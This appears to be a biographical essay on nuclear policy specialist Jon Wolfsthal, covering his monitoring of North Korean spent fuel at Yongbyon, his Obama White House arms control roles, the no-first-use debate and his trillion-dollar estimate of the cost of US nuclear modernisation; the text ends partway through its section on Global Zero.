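# Jon Wolfsthal: A Career in Nuclear Arms Control and Global Risk

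## Early career: monitoring North Korea's nuclear fuel, then Carnegie and CSIS

Jon B. Wolfsthal is an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy. He worked as a US monitor inside a North Korean nuclear complex in the 1990s, held White House posts under President Obama, and has spent most of the rest of his career at research institutes and advocacy groups. Biographies from the Carnegie Endowment (*Jon Wolfsthal*), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS's *Jon B. Wolfsthal*) give most of the outline:

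- 1988: bachelor's degree in political science, Emory University; later graduate study at George Washington University
- from 1991 at the latest: Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons treaties
- mid-1990s: US Department of Energy, including service as on-site monitor in North Korea in 1995 and 1996
- by 1999, until at least mid-2003: Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as associate and then deputy director of its Non-Proliferation Project
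- between Carnegie and 2009: senior fellow, Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS)
- 2009–2012: special adviser to Vice President Biden and a director for nonproliferation at the National Security Council
- 2012–2014: deputy director, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Monterey
- 2014–2017: special assistant to President Obama and senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council
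- after the White House: nonresident scholar at Carnegie, and senior adviser to Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons (he was still there in March 2023, according to the Midcoast Forum's *Jon Wolfsthal* (2023))
- from 2022: member of the State Department's International Security Advisory Board
- by December 2023: director of global risk at FAS, which he had left by March 2026
- now: fellow at Pax Sapiens

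Nonproliferation means stopping more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that states already have, usually with a way to check compliance. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the response would outweigh any gain. Wolfsthal's posting to North Korea in the mid-1990s was direct nonproliferation work, aimed at keeping used reactor fuel stored in a pond from reaching a plant that could turn it into material for bombs. His later government work involved all three.

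Wolfsthal began following North Korea's nuclear programme in 1991 as an analyst at the Arms Control Association. He watched the dispute grow through 1994 while reporters pressed the association for information. He recalled this in late 2000 in a joint presentation with David Albright, who ran the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks nuclear programmes.

### Why 8,000 fuel rods mattered

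North Korea's largest working reactor, at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, had an electrical output of only 5 megawatts and burned natural uranium metal. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium as the reactor runs, and a chemical plant can then dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. North Korea had built a reprocessing plant a quarter of a mile away. In the spring of 1994 the reactor's operators unloaded its entire core, about 8,000 rods, before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes, could examine the fuel. The rods held enough plutonium for five or six weapons.

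The fuel rods were also evidence of how much plutonium North Korea could have separated. In 1992 it had told the IAEA that it had separated only a tiny amount, roughly 100 grams by Albright's account. The agency's samples did not fit that claim, because the mix of plutonium isotopes in one waste tank did not match the mix in another. One explanation was that the operators had replaced the whole core when the reactor stood idle for 100 days in 1989, then secretly reprocessed the old fuel, which would have given them enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea said it had removed only a small number of rods, and that most of the 8,000 had been in the reactor since it first ran. Fuel loaded in 1986 would have spent longer in the reactor than fuel loaded in 1989, so good measurements of the rods could have shown which account was true.

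The United States and North Korea came close to war over this before they signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the construction of two much larger reactors, under IAEA monitoring. In exchange, it would receive two light-water power reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the lost energy, and steps towards normal diplomatic and economic relations. North Korea would not reprocess the spent fuel, which would go into safe storage and eventually leave the country.

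North Korea did not have to give the IAEA a full accounting of its past nuclear activities until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear components arrived. Albright at first thought this delay was a useful strategy, though nobody had expected it to last so long.

### Canning the fuel

Wolfsthal called the state of the pond "a nuclear engineer's nightmare". North Korea had designed the fuel for quick reprocessing, and the fuel's magnesium cladding (the metal jacket around the uranium) corroded in water. The rods sat in stacked baskets in stagnant water, with no working purification system.

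Robert Alvarez (2003), the senior Energy Department official on the first US visit in November 1994, described algae on the pool's surface and water so cloudy with corroded magnesium that he could barely see the rods. The North Koreans had added lye to slow the corrosion, but this risked opening pinholes in the cladding. If water reaches the uranium through such holes, the reaction produces explosive hydrogen, and wet uranium metal can catch fire when removed from the pool. Securing and monitoring the fuel as it was would therefore not have been enough.

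Alvarez's account and Wolfsthal's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) together describe the remedy in some detail. US contractors brought special equipment and North Korea supplied the labour. The crews partitioned off an area of clean water in the pool so that observers could see the work. Using remote instruments, they brushed and rinsed each rod underwater and put about 20 of them into each stainless steel can. They fastened the lid with some 20 bolts and, through a valve in it, replaced the water with argon and a little oxygen to slow further corrosion. Every can had a serial number, and the IAEA and the Energy Department recorded how many rods went into each. The cans then went into underwater racks, which the IAEA fitted with seals that would show tampering.

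The crews filled about 400 cans this way, and Alvarez put the cost at about $20 million. Wolfsthal said the canning ran from May 1996 to April 2000 and covered 7,924 rods, leaving only broken pieces on the floor of the pool. Alvarez said the rods were safely encased by October 1997. The dates may differ because Alvarez was counting the bulk of the fuel and Wolfsthal included the last remnants, but Wolfsthal's dates are more specific.

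Part of his service, in 1995, therefore came before the first fuel rod was canned. By his account, the Americans slept in a guesthouse at the foot of a hill, with a guard who carried an AK-47. A driver took them to the fuel building in the morning, and they worked until lunch and then until six. They rotated so that, with a few small lapses, an American was always at the site. He described the work as a team effort and claimed no particular result as his own.

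Record-keeping was the contentious part of the job. The Americans and the IAEA wanted to note which basket each rod came from, but the North Koreans, he said, kept trying to mix the rods up. North Korea let the teams weigh each rod to confirm that it was uranium and take a basic gamma reading to confirm that it had been in a reactor. It refused the detailed spectral measurements that would have helped to show how long each rod had been there. The monitors secured the plutonium but lost much of the information about the rods' history, and the missing measurements would matter again in 2003.

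### The case for a deal, and the charge of blackmail

By September 1999 Wolfsthal was an associate at Carnegie, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington. The Agreed Framework was in trouble by then. North Korea had threatened to test a long-range missile, the Taepo-Dong II, then loosely pledged to hold off while talks with Washington continued. On 21 September The Christian Science Monitor published his *Second Chance in North Korea* (1999). Carnegie's site lists another of his pieces, *Seizing an Opportunity in North Korea* (1999), under the same date.

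He wanted Washington to trade concessions with North Korea in stages. The United States would open a consulate in Pyongyang in return for a written promise not to flight-test long-range missiles. Washington and its allies would lift key sanctions in return for a signed and verified commitment not to sell missile technology abroad, above all to Iran or Pakistan. A wider diplomatic and economic package, similar to the one former defence secretary William Perry had proposed, could follow once the freeze on missiles and nuclear work had allowed time for talks. He based part of his case on his experience with the team carrying out the 1994 deal, writing that the North Koreans really valued normal ties with the United States.

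He also partly blamed Washington. The Clinton administration had been slow to deliver fuel oil and open up relations, mainly because of opposition in Congress, and had lost interest whenever North Korea left the headlines. His figures from late 2000 support this criticism. Oil deliveries for that fiscal year were 40,000 to 60,000 tons behind. The first new reactor, due in 2003, looked more likely to be finished in 2010, and the consortium building it had spent about $400 million of an estimated $4.6 billion. Full inspections depended on progress on the reactors, so construction delays also postponed when North Korea had to account for its past nuclear activities.

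Wolfsthal expected conservatives in Congress to call any new deal capitulation to blackmail. The argument is that North Korea makes a threat, is rewarded for withdrawing it, keeps the means to repeat it, and learns that threats work. Wolfsthal wrote that nobody likes relations that improve only through bluff. But he argued that if North Korea finished its long-range missiles and exported them, it would set off an arms race in East Asia, which would hurt the United States and its allies far more than a deal would.

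This is a decent reply to someone who thinks the deal too expensive, but a weaker one to someone worried about the next threat, since Wolfsthal himself described a "fixed pattern of brinkmanship" and proposed to pay again. He implied that the pattern came partly from Washington's failure to deliver the first time. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

### After the freeze: "Getting Back to Go"

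The test never came. In October 2002 US officials told North Korea they knew of its secret programme to enrich uranium, which can be used to make a bomb without plutonium. Washington suspended the oil shipments in November. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals in December, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and then announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Alvarez reported that the Bush administration refused two-way talks, saying it would not give in to "nuclear blackmail".

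Wolfsthal presented "Getting Back to Go" at a workshop in Washington on 27 January 2003, less than a month after the inspectors left. He asked how fast North Korea could use the fuel he had helped guard, and what it would take to freeze the programme again.

He estimated that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. Carnegie assumed 5 kilograms per weapon, so that was enough for five or six weapons.

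The timing depended on how quickly the North Koreans could empty the cans. With all four canning stations at the pond running, they might empty 8 to 10 a day, or all 400 in 40 to 50 days. But two stations were in poor shape or broken, and the technicians had never used a third efficiently. At a quarter of the speed, emptying the cans would take 160 to 200 days. Wolfsthal knew the technicians could cut corners when motivated, so he treated these figures as rough and estimated one to six months.

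A first bomb would require emptying far fewer cans. By his figures, each can held between 62 and 75 grams of plutonium, so 67 to 80 cans contained enough for one weapon. Crews could empty that many in seven to ten days at the fast rate, or in four to six weeks at the slow one. They would still have to reprocess the fuel and build the weapon, but the cans were never much of a barrier. They kept the fuel stable and made tampering visible, but tampering would be detected only if inspectors were there to check.

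Restarting the reactor was the slower threat. North Korea said it could do so within weeks, and press accounts said 2,000 fresh rods were already loaded. Once running, the reactor would make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for one weapon. Alvarez thought a year of nearly continuous running would yield enough for five or six weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the several years the core had taken to build up 25 to 30 kilograms. The two unfinished reactors would have made far more, 56 and 220 kilograms a year, enough for 11 and 44 weapons respectively, but both were years from completion.

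Wolfsthal thought that returning inspectors could only partly restore the old freeze. If they found the cans apparently untouched, they could look for disturbed silt on the lids and damaged bolts, test whether the argon was still inside, and weigh the cans to compare them with old records, which existed for a quarter to a third of the cans. They could also open a sample and measure the rods. But they could not confirm that each rod was the original, because North Korea had refused the detailed measurements in the 1990s. Even in the best case, the work might take months or years and would end in a judgement call.

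By June he was less optimistic about some of this. He updated the paper as a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment and Nautilus Institute's *Verifying North Korean Nuclear Disarmament* (2003), which also had chapters by Fred McGoldrick on uranium enrichment and Seongwhun Cheon on forms of inspection. The reactor was running again, and nobody outside North Korea could say publicly where the old fuel was. In January US officials had told him they were confident they would detect the start of reprocessing, but now they were not totally confident. If reprocessing had begun, inspectors could compare the fuel going in with the plutonium and waste coming out. But they could not rule out a hidden pipe without demolishing the plant, and some doubt about whether North Korea had a bomb would remain under any agreement.

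He also warned that the programme, if left unchecked, could supply plutonium for as many as six new weapons by the end of 2003 and 200 by 2010. The 2010 figure depended on the larger reactors, which North Korea never finished. The 2003 warning proved more accurate. North Korea reprocessed the stored fuel and turned the plutonium into metal that year, then began unloading another 8,000 rods in April 2005. US estimates were that it extracted a further 10 to 14 kilograms of plutonium from those rods. By August 2006, Larry Niksch's report for Congress, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2006), was warning of an open "nuclear breakout". North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

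Critics of the Agreed Framework could cite North Korea's uranium enrichment, which McGoldrick said became a serious effort in the late 1990s. Wolfsthal's 1999 statement that the country's nuclear programme "remains frozen" was therefore true of Yongbyon but probably not of the country as a whole. Defenders could answer that the fuel rods stayed in the pond for eight years and became bomb material within months of the deal's end. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded in *What I Found in North Korea* (2010) that ending the agreement had given Pyongyang an excuse to leave the treaty, reprocess the fuel and build its first bomb. He faulted the Bush administration for ending it without preparing for the consequences.

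Hecker's reading fits the sequence of events on plutonium, the quicker route to a weapon, better than the blackmail argument does. But that doesn't show that North Korea would have given up enrichment for a better-run deal. Hecker didn't see much promise in the alternatives either. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), he ruled out a military attack and called tighter sanctions a dead end.

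### "Deadly Arsenals" and CSIS

Wolfsthal's best-known work from Carnegie is the reference book *Deadly Arsenals: Tracking Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). He and Miriam Rajkumar wrote it with Joseph Cirincione, who directed the Non-Proliferation Project. It catalogues, country by country, the world's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and the missiles that could deliver the weapons. "Getting Back to Go" takes its assumption of 5 kilograms per weapon and some of its reactor figures from the book. Wolfsthal also co-wrote *Universal Compliance*, a Carnegie strategy for nuclear security, with George Perkovich, Jessica Tuchman Mathews, Cirincione and others.

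From Carnegie he went to CSIS, another Washington policy institute, as a senior fellow. He moved after June 2003, when he was still Carnegie's deputy project director, and left CSIS before joining Biden's staff in March 2009. On 14 October 2006, five days after the North Korean test, the New York Times published his essay "Behind Enemy Reactors", which returned to the subject of his months at Yongbyon. His best-documented publication with CSIS is *Project Atom 2023*, a study of what US nuclear forces should look like through 2035. He wrote it with Heather Williams, Franklin Miller and six others, long after he had left the CSIS staff.

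## Work in the White House, 2009–2012 and 2014–2017

Wolfsthal joined Vice President Biden's staff in March 2009. The Arms Control Association (2009) listed him that May as Biden's special adviser for weapons of mass destruction and nonproliferation policy. He was also a director for nonproliferation on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), where the president and senior cabinet members decide foreign and defence policy. He left in March 2012 and returned on 1 December 2014 as the NSC's senior director for arms control and nonproliferation.

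### How the jobs worked

A senior director on the National Security Council (NSC) staff tries to get the departments to agree on a common position, or at least to state clearly where they disagree. The State Department negotiates treaties, the Defense Department operates the weapons and the Energy Department builds the warheads. Senior directors rarely negotiate treaties themselves. Under rules Obama issued in February 2009, NSC staff chaired working committees of officials from the departments, the military and the intelligence agencies. These committees drafted the options. Disputes they could not settle went up to the departments' deputy heads, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president, who decided. The senior director then had to make sure the departments carried out the decision.

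The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *CNS Deputy Director Appointed to National Security Council* (2014), similarly described the second post as that of principal adviser to Obama on these subjects and coordinator of government policy. The Carnegie Endowment went further and called him the most senior White House official "setting and implementing" nuclear policy. "Setting" overstates his role, because the national security adviser, Susan Rice, outranked him and Obama made the decisions.

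Wolfsthal was one of many in his first job, and the Arms Control Association's 2009 list has 25 names, with Gary Samore as the White House coordinator for arms control. Biden's office announced Wolfsthal's appointment, and he later spoke in public as senior director, so he clearly held both posts. His part in particular policies is harder to establish because the evidence is mostly biographical notes from institutes he worked with afterwards.

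### The Prague agenda

In Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seek "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons". He promised a new treaty with Russia, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in US strategy, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and a four-year effort to secure vulnerable nuclear material worldwide. He also promised to keep an effective arsenal for as long as nuclear weapons existed. Wolfsthal had been in his job only a few weeks, and neither Carnegie nor CNAS credits him with a part in the speech.

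The effort to secure nuclear material led to the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in April 2010. Delegations from 47 countries endorsed the four-year goal, and many brought their own pledges. Ukraine, for example, agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium. The pledges were voluntary, and the summit largely did not cover military stocks, which hold most of the world's bomb-usable material. Some accounts put Wolfsthal on the US delegation, but CNAS says only that he worked on securing vulnerable materials.

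That same month the administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, the government's formal statement of what its nuclear weapons are for. In it, the United States promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none and were keeping their nonproliferation commitments, but reserved the right to revise that promise if biological weapons became dangerous enough.

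The harder question was whether to declare that the "sole purpose" of US nuclear weapons was to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. Most analysts, including one writing in a 2021 Brookings policy brief, treat this as equivalent to a promise of no first use. Obama declined to make the declaration, and his administration instead promised to "work to establish conditions" for adopting such a policy safely, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review*.

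Steve Fetter, formerly of the White House science office, and Wolfsthal give two reasons for that decision in *No First Use and Credible Deterrence* (2018). They write in one passage that Obama judged non-nuclear forces not yet good enough, and in another that the main worry was how allies would react. The two reasons are compatible, but the first calls for better conventional weapons and the second for persuading allies. Six years later, the persuasion was lacking. Carnegie and CNAS both say Wolfsthal helped develop policy through the review, but neither attributes a specific part of it to him.

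### New START

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It replaced a 1991 treaty that had expired the previous December. Each side could have no more than:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with each heavy bomber counting as one
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

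There was no limit on warheads in storage or on short-range weapons, of which Russia had many more.

Twice a year the two countries exchanged data on their forces and their locations. Each could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with undeployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads under their covers. Since the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would pick, false declarations were risky. The treaty fixed the inspectors' rights in advance, whereas at Yongbyon Wolfsthal's team had taken only the measurements North Korea would allow.

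The Senate approved the New START treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. To win Republican votes, the administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants. This promise linked Obama's main arms control success as president to the rebuilding programme for which critics later faulted him.

CNAS says Wolfsthal "helped negotiate" the treaty and secure its ratification, while Carnegie says he "supported" both. Carnegie's wording is safer because Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department led the American negotiators in Geneva. Biden led the campaign for votes in the Senate, and Wolfsthal, as his adviser, more likely contributed to that campaign.

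New START took effect in February 2011, and Biden, as president, agreed with Russia in 2021 to extend it for five years. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, when the treaty was the last arms control pact between the United States and Russia (Roberts, 2023, *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer*). Its expiry on 5 February 2026 ended the only remaining legal caps on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, along with the right to inspect them.

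### Russia, the 2015 treaty conference and Hiroshima

When Wolfsthal returned to the White House in December 2014, Russia had annexed Crimea and the prospects for another treaty were poor. The United States had accused Russia of breaching the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied this and made counter-accusations. Bradley (2015), in *Allies Know Russia Continues to Violate INF Treaty*, reported a speech at the State Department in which Wolfsthal said that Russia was unwilling to discuss the violation seriously. He compared Russia to the lightbulb in the joke about psychiatrists, which has to want to change, and said that Washington was weighing diplomatic, economic and military responses.

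James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, had complained a day earlier that Washington was releasing too little evidence to make the charge convincing. He proposed that Russia show the United States the suspect missiles and, in return, be allowed to inspect US missile-defence launchers in Romania and Poland. Acton doubted that Moscow would accept, but thought the offer would help Washington win the argument internationally. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

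The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which members hold every five years, also failed that spring, ending in May after four weeks in New York without an agreed final document. The immediate cause was a dispute over the Middle East. In 2010 the members had called for a conference by 2012 on ridding the region of weapons of mass destruction, but it had never met. Under the 2015 draft, the UN secretary-general would have had to convene it by 1 March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this plan. The United States objected to the deadline, which it considered arbitrary, and to a process that did not require the consent of every state in the region. That consent mattered most for Israel, a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty.

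Many countries without nuclear weapons were also unhappy with how little the draft asked of the nuclear powers, and in 2017, 122 of them voted for a separate treaty banning the weapons. Wolfsthal's office existed to do work such as coordinating the American position for the conference. But Adam Scheinman, Obama's special representative for nonproliferation, was responsible for representing the United States there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kahl Tapped as Biden Aide*.

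Wolfsthal's thinking is better documented on Obama's visit to Hiroshima in May 2016, the first by a sitting president. He discussed it at the White House that July with the city's newspaper, the Chugoku Shimbun. Japan supported a world without nuclear weapons but relied on American ones for its security. He said officials had concluded that the visit could strengthen the alliance and still promote a smaller role for nuclear weapons. Obama announced no new disarmament measures in Hiroshima. Kanazaki and Okata (2016), in *Summer of President Obama's visit to Hiroshima*, saw a deep but hidden gap between Washington's step-by-step approach and the survivors' call for a legal ban.

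### The 2016 debate on first use

On 6 June 2016 Benjamin Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, listed the nuclear steps Obama was still considering. According to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Weighs Nuclear Options* (2016), they were further cuts to warheads in reserve, a smaller role for nuclear weapons, support for the norm against testing, and monitoring of more nuclear material. Obama was also reviewing the plans to rebuild the arsenal. In his July interview, Wolfsthal did not deny that a no-first-use declaration was among the options. The press reported on the possible declaration four days later.

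Reif and Kimball (2016), who supported the change, wrote that the president's national security cabinet had met three times on the subject by late August. One option was a no-first-use policy, under which the United States would declare that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, when its own survival or an ally's was at stake. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2020) wrote in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART7* that Obama wanted a no-first-use policy.

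Secretary of State John Kerry, Defence Secretary Ash Carter and Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz opposed the no-first-use proposal, as did allies in Europe and Asia, according to *'No First Use' Nuclear Policy Proposal Assailed by U.S. Cabinet Officials, Allies* (Sonne, Lubold and Lee, 2016). Carter reportedly argued that it could unsettle allies enough for some to seek their own nuclear weapons. Yet in 2007 he and Moniz had belonged to an advisory group that called nuclear weapons "much less credible" against conventional, chemical or biological attack. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a nuclear threat may still reassure allies even if enemies doubt it.

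In early September, Sanger and Broad (2016), in *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Obama would probably drop the idea. Burns (2016), in *Trump's stance on nuclear restraint is ambiguous*, reported that the administration was still considering it at the end of the month. Obama left office without adopting it.

Wolfsthal later cited Japan's objections as the main reason Obama did not adopt a no-first-use policy. He and Fetter cited press reports that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had personally objected and that Tokyo feared a weaker American commitment. They considered the fear mistaken but decisive. Geller (2021), in *What Experts and Senior Officials Have Said About Adopting a No-First-Use*, a Heritage Foundation report opposing the policy, quotes Wolfsthal as saying that "we got a call" from Abe's office and that the objection "had almost everything to do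 with China". Neither account includes what he advised Obama to do.

By 2018 he was publicly arguing for no first use. He and Fetter divided extended deterrence, the American commitment to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, into two promises. The first, to retaliate if someone attacks an ally with nuclear weapons, would remain under a no-first-use policy. The second is to start a nuclear war over a conventional attack. They doubted anyone would believe that promise against Russia or China, because keeping it could lead to the destruction of American cities.

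They tested this against possible wars. Nobody would use nuclear weapons over the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that Japan and China both claim. In a war over Taiwan, China might fire conventional missiles at American bases in Japan. But some Chinese missile bases hold both nuclear and conventional weapons, so an American nuclear strike on one could look like the start of an attempt to destroy China's whole nuclear force. China might then retaliate against Japan, which the American nuclear threat was meant to protect.

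In the debate *Nuclear First-Use and Presidential Authority* (Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues, 2019), Wolfsthal developed the case for an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He argued that a North Korean leader who expected an American first strike would have reason to launch early. He wanted to back the promise with physical changes, such as taking missiles off alert and storing warheads separately, so that others could see any preparation for first use and have time to respond.

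John Harvey, another contributor, asked whether North Korea would be more willing to use chemical or biological weapons if it did not fear a nuclear response. He also warned that some allies could build their own nuclear weapons fairly quickly. He doubted that other countries would copy the pledge, since several wanted nuclear weapons to offset American conventional strength.

In response to the argument about chemical and biological weapons, Wolfsthal said that the United States did not know where all of North Korea's weapons were, and that nuclear threats would push North Korea's leaders to consider using their own nuclear weapons first. This is a good argument against carrying out the threat but a weaker one against making it, because even a small chance of a nuclear response might make North Korea more cautious. He and Fetter accepted that the first-use option might help deter attacks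 on Japan, but asked whether that benefit was worth the added risk of nuclear war.

Wolfsthal found it hard to name an ally that would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a change in declared policy. He was probably right, but allies' objections had been enough to stop the change in 2016. In 2019 he wrote that it had to come through "sustained consultation" with them, and the Obama White House had left only a few months for that.

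Biden came close to his former adviser's position in January 2017, when he said it was hard to imagine a plausible case where American first use would be necessary or make sense. He promised in 2020 to adopt "sole purpose", but as president he kept a version of Obama's policy, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

### Few cuts after 2010

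In June 2016, Rhodes counted New START, the security summits, the reduced role for nuclear weapons and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as successes. He acknowledged that the administration had not stopped North Korea's programme, ratified the test ban or achieved reductions beyond New START.

Critics added that a president who had called for a world without nuclear weapons was rebuilding the whole arsenal. *Obama unlikely to adopt no-first-use policy for nuclear weapons* (Physics Today, 2016) put the cost at $1 trillion. Obama's defenders could point out that in 2013 he had proposed negotiating cuts of up to a third in deployed strategic weapons, and Moscow did not take up the offer. He also kept retiring older warheads, and the stockpile fell from 5,113 in September 2009 to 4,018 in September 2016. But Russia's refusal does not explain the rebuilding plans, because, according to Rhodes,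 the administration had drawn them up early in its first term, when it expected larger defence budgets.

Most of the Prague agenda's successes came while Wolfsthal was a junior member of a large team. When he held the senior post, Russia refused to negotiate and the cabinet did not support the boldest remaining option. In its 2018 review, the Trump administration widened the circumstances in which it would consider using nuclear weapons first.

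## Analysis and advocacy outside government: the cost and size of the US arsenal

Between his two White House jobs, Wolfsthal was deputy director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, part of what is now the Middlebury Institute. There, he and his colleagues estimated the total cost of the Obama administration's plan to replace almost every US nuclear delivery system. By his account, nobody had done so before.

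### "The Trillion Dollar Nuclear Triad"

All three parts of the US nuclear triad were ageing at the same time: long-range bombers, ballistic missile submarines, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos. Official estimates covered only ten years and stopped just before the mid-2020s, when the largest costs were due to begin. In its study, published on 7 January 2014, the Monterey team looked 30 years ahead and concluded that maintaining the existing forces and buying their replacements would cost more than $1 trillion.

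The Center for Nonproliferation Studies listed the main items:

- $100 billion for 100 new bombers, including some $45 billion that the government had not acknowledged
- $30–40 billion for the nuclear weapons and cruise missiles they would carry
- $20–120 billion for new ICBMs, with the top figure covering mobile launchers or some other unusual way of basing them
- about $350 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains and builds warheads

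If these items don't overlap, they total between $500 billion and $610 billion. New submarines and the cost of running the existing forces would account for most of the rest.

The team used the government's projections and added nothing for delays or overruns, although such programmes routinely go over budget. It also left out dismantling old weapons, cleaning up contaminated sites, and pensions. These choices kept the total down, but the warhead figure may have pushed it up, because it assumed more than $11 billion a year when Congress had recently refused to provide more than $8 billion. Holding the agency to $8 billion a year for 30 years would take about $110 billion off the total.

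The study also questioned whether industry could build everything on time. Between 2024 and 2029, the plans called for five submarines, 72 bombers and 240 ICBMs, more delivery vehicles than China, Britain and France had combined. Wolfsthal worried that the United States would try to build everything at once, fail, and end up with fewer weapons than it had planned.

Supporters of the programme called the study alarmist and said its costs were inflated to turn politicians against the programme. Later estimates don't support that charge. In July 2014 the National Defense Panel, which wanted to keep the triad, put the cost of modernising it at $600 billion to $1 trillion over 30 years, the Arms Control Association reported. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *New estimates put cost of US nuclear weapons upgrade at $963 billion* described the findings of a think tank that works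 closely with the Pentagon. The Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* covers the period closest in length to the study's and put the cost at $1.2 trillion. Only $399 billion of that was for modernisation, so most of the money would go on running nuclear forces rather than replacing them.

One can accept Wolfsthal's trillion-dollar estimate and still think the arsenal affordable. Brookings' *Nukes Dollars and Sense* calculated that the Monterey figure averaged about $33 billion a year, and put strategic forces at roughly 6.5 percent of the defence budget. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Modernization* later gave a similar share, 6.4 percent, but a much smaller total of $230–290 billion for 2018 to 2040. It expressed that total as a share of the Defense Department's own budget, whereas about a third of the Monterey total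 was Energy Department money.

### A trillion dollars in ten years

In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, published *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034*. Its total was close to the Monterey estimate but covered a third as many years.

| | Monterey study, 2014 | CBO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 years | 10 years (2025–2034) |
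| Total | more than $1 trillion | $946 billion |
| Average per year | about $33 billion | about $95 billion |
| Allowance for overruns | none | $129 billion |
| Command and early-warning systems | not among the main items | $154 billion |
| Cleaning up old sites | left out | left out |

Wolfsthal has presented the CBO figure as vindication, saying that people called a trillion dollars over 30 years extreme and that it turned out to be a trillion over ten. But this comparison overstates the growth. Without the overrun allowance and the command systems, CBO's total falls to $663 billion, or about $66 billion a year, which is twice the Monterey average, not three times. CBO also did not adjust for inflation, and its decade includes the years when the Monterey team had expected the highest costs.

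The new total was, however, 25 percent above CBO's estimate of two years earlier, and $93 billion of the increase fell in years that both estimates covered. Much of this came from Sentinel, the new ICBM, and CBO had not yet included the large further increase that an official review of the programme had found. CBO expected nuclear forces to take 8.4 percent of planned defence spending over the decade, compared with 3.9 percent in 2014.

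Wolfsthal answered the charge of alarmism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Costs for U.S. Nuclear Weapon Programs Continue to Spiral Out of Control*. He noted that the Pentagon still had no comprehensive nuclear budget, which the 2014 study had recommended, and compared this to buying a house without knowing the price. He blamed part of Sentinel's problems on the first Trump administration, which he said had skipped the normal reviews and rushed into a contract with a single supplier. In 2024 the programme's costs grew past the limit set by the Nunn–McCurdy Act, a law meant to catch runaway weapons spending. The Air Force may now have to keep its old Minuteman III missiles until 2050, which Sentinel's supporters had called impossible.

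Wolfsthal's claim that Sentinel would cost $126 billion over the next ten years looks wrong. That number matches CBO's figure for everything the Defense Department will spend on ICBMs, including running the Minuteman force. He has also given two accounts of what the study recommended. In this reply he said the team had suggested staggering the new systems but had not pushed the idea as a recommendation. A year later he said they had recommended it.

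Eleven months after estimating the programme's cost, Wolfsthal joined the National Security Council staff of President Obama, whose administration was funding it. The White House had announced a review of the plans in August 2014, so his criticism of their cost was timely. The programme still went ahead, and there is no public record of what he argued for inside the government.

### Global Zero and the first Trump administration

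After leaving the White House in 2017, Wolfsthal became a senior adviser to Global Zero, and by 2018 he was directing its Nuclear Crisis Group, a panel of former diplomats, military commanders and other specialists from nuclear-armed and allied countries. Its co-chairs were Richard Burt and Thomas Pickering, both former American ambassadors, and James Cartwright, a retired general. According to Global Zero's *Steps to De-Escalate*, the group met in Vienna in spring 2017 to examine the places where a nuclear war seemed most likely to start: Korea, South Asia, the border between Russia and NATO, and the waters where American and Chinese forces meet.

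Its proposals that June were mostly about communication. Salon (2017) reported that the group wanted Washington to open a dialogue with North Korea, NATO and Russian officers to speak directly, and India and Pakistan to set up a nuclear hotline. The group reasoned that a misunderstanding could turn a crisis nuclear even if neither side wanted it.

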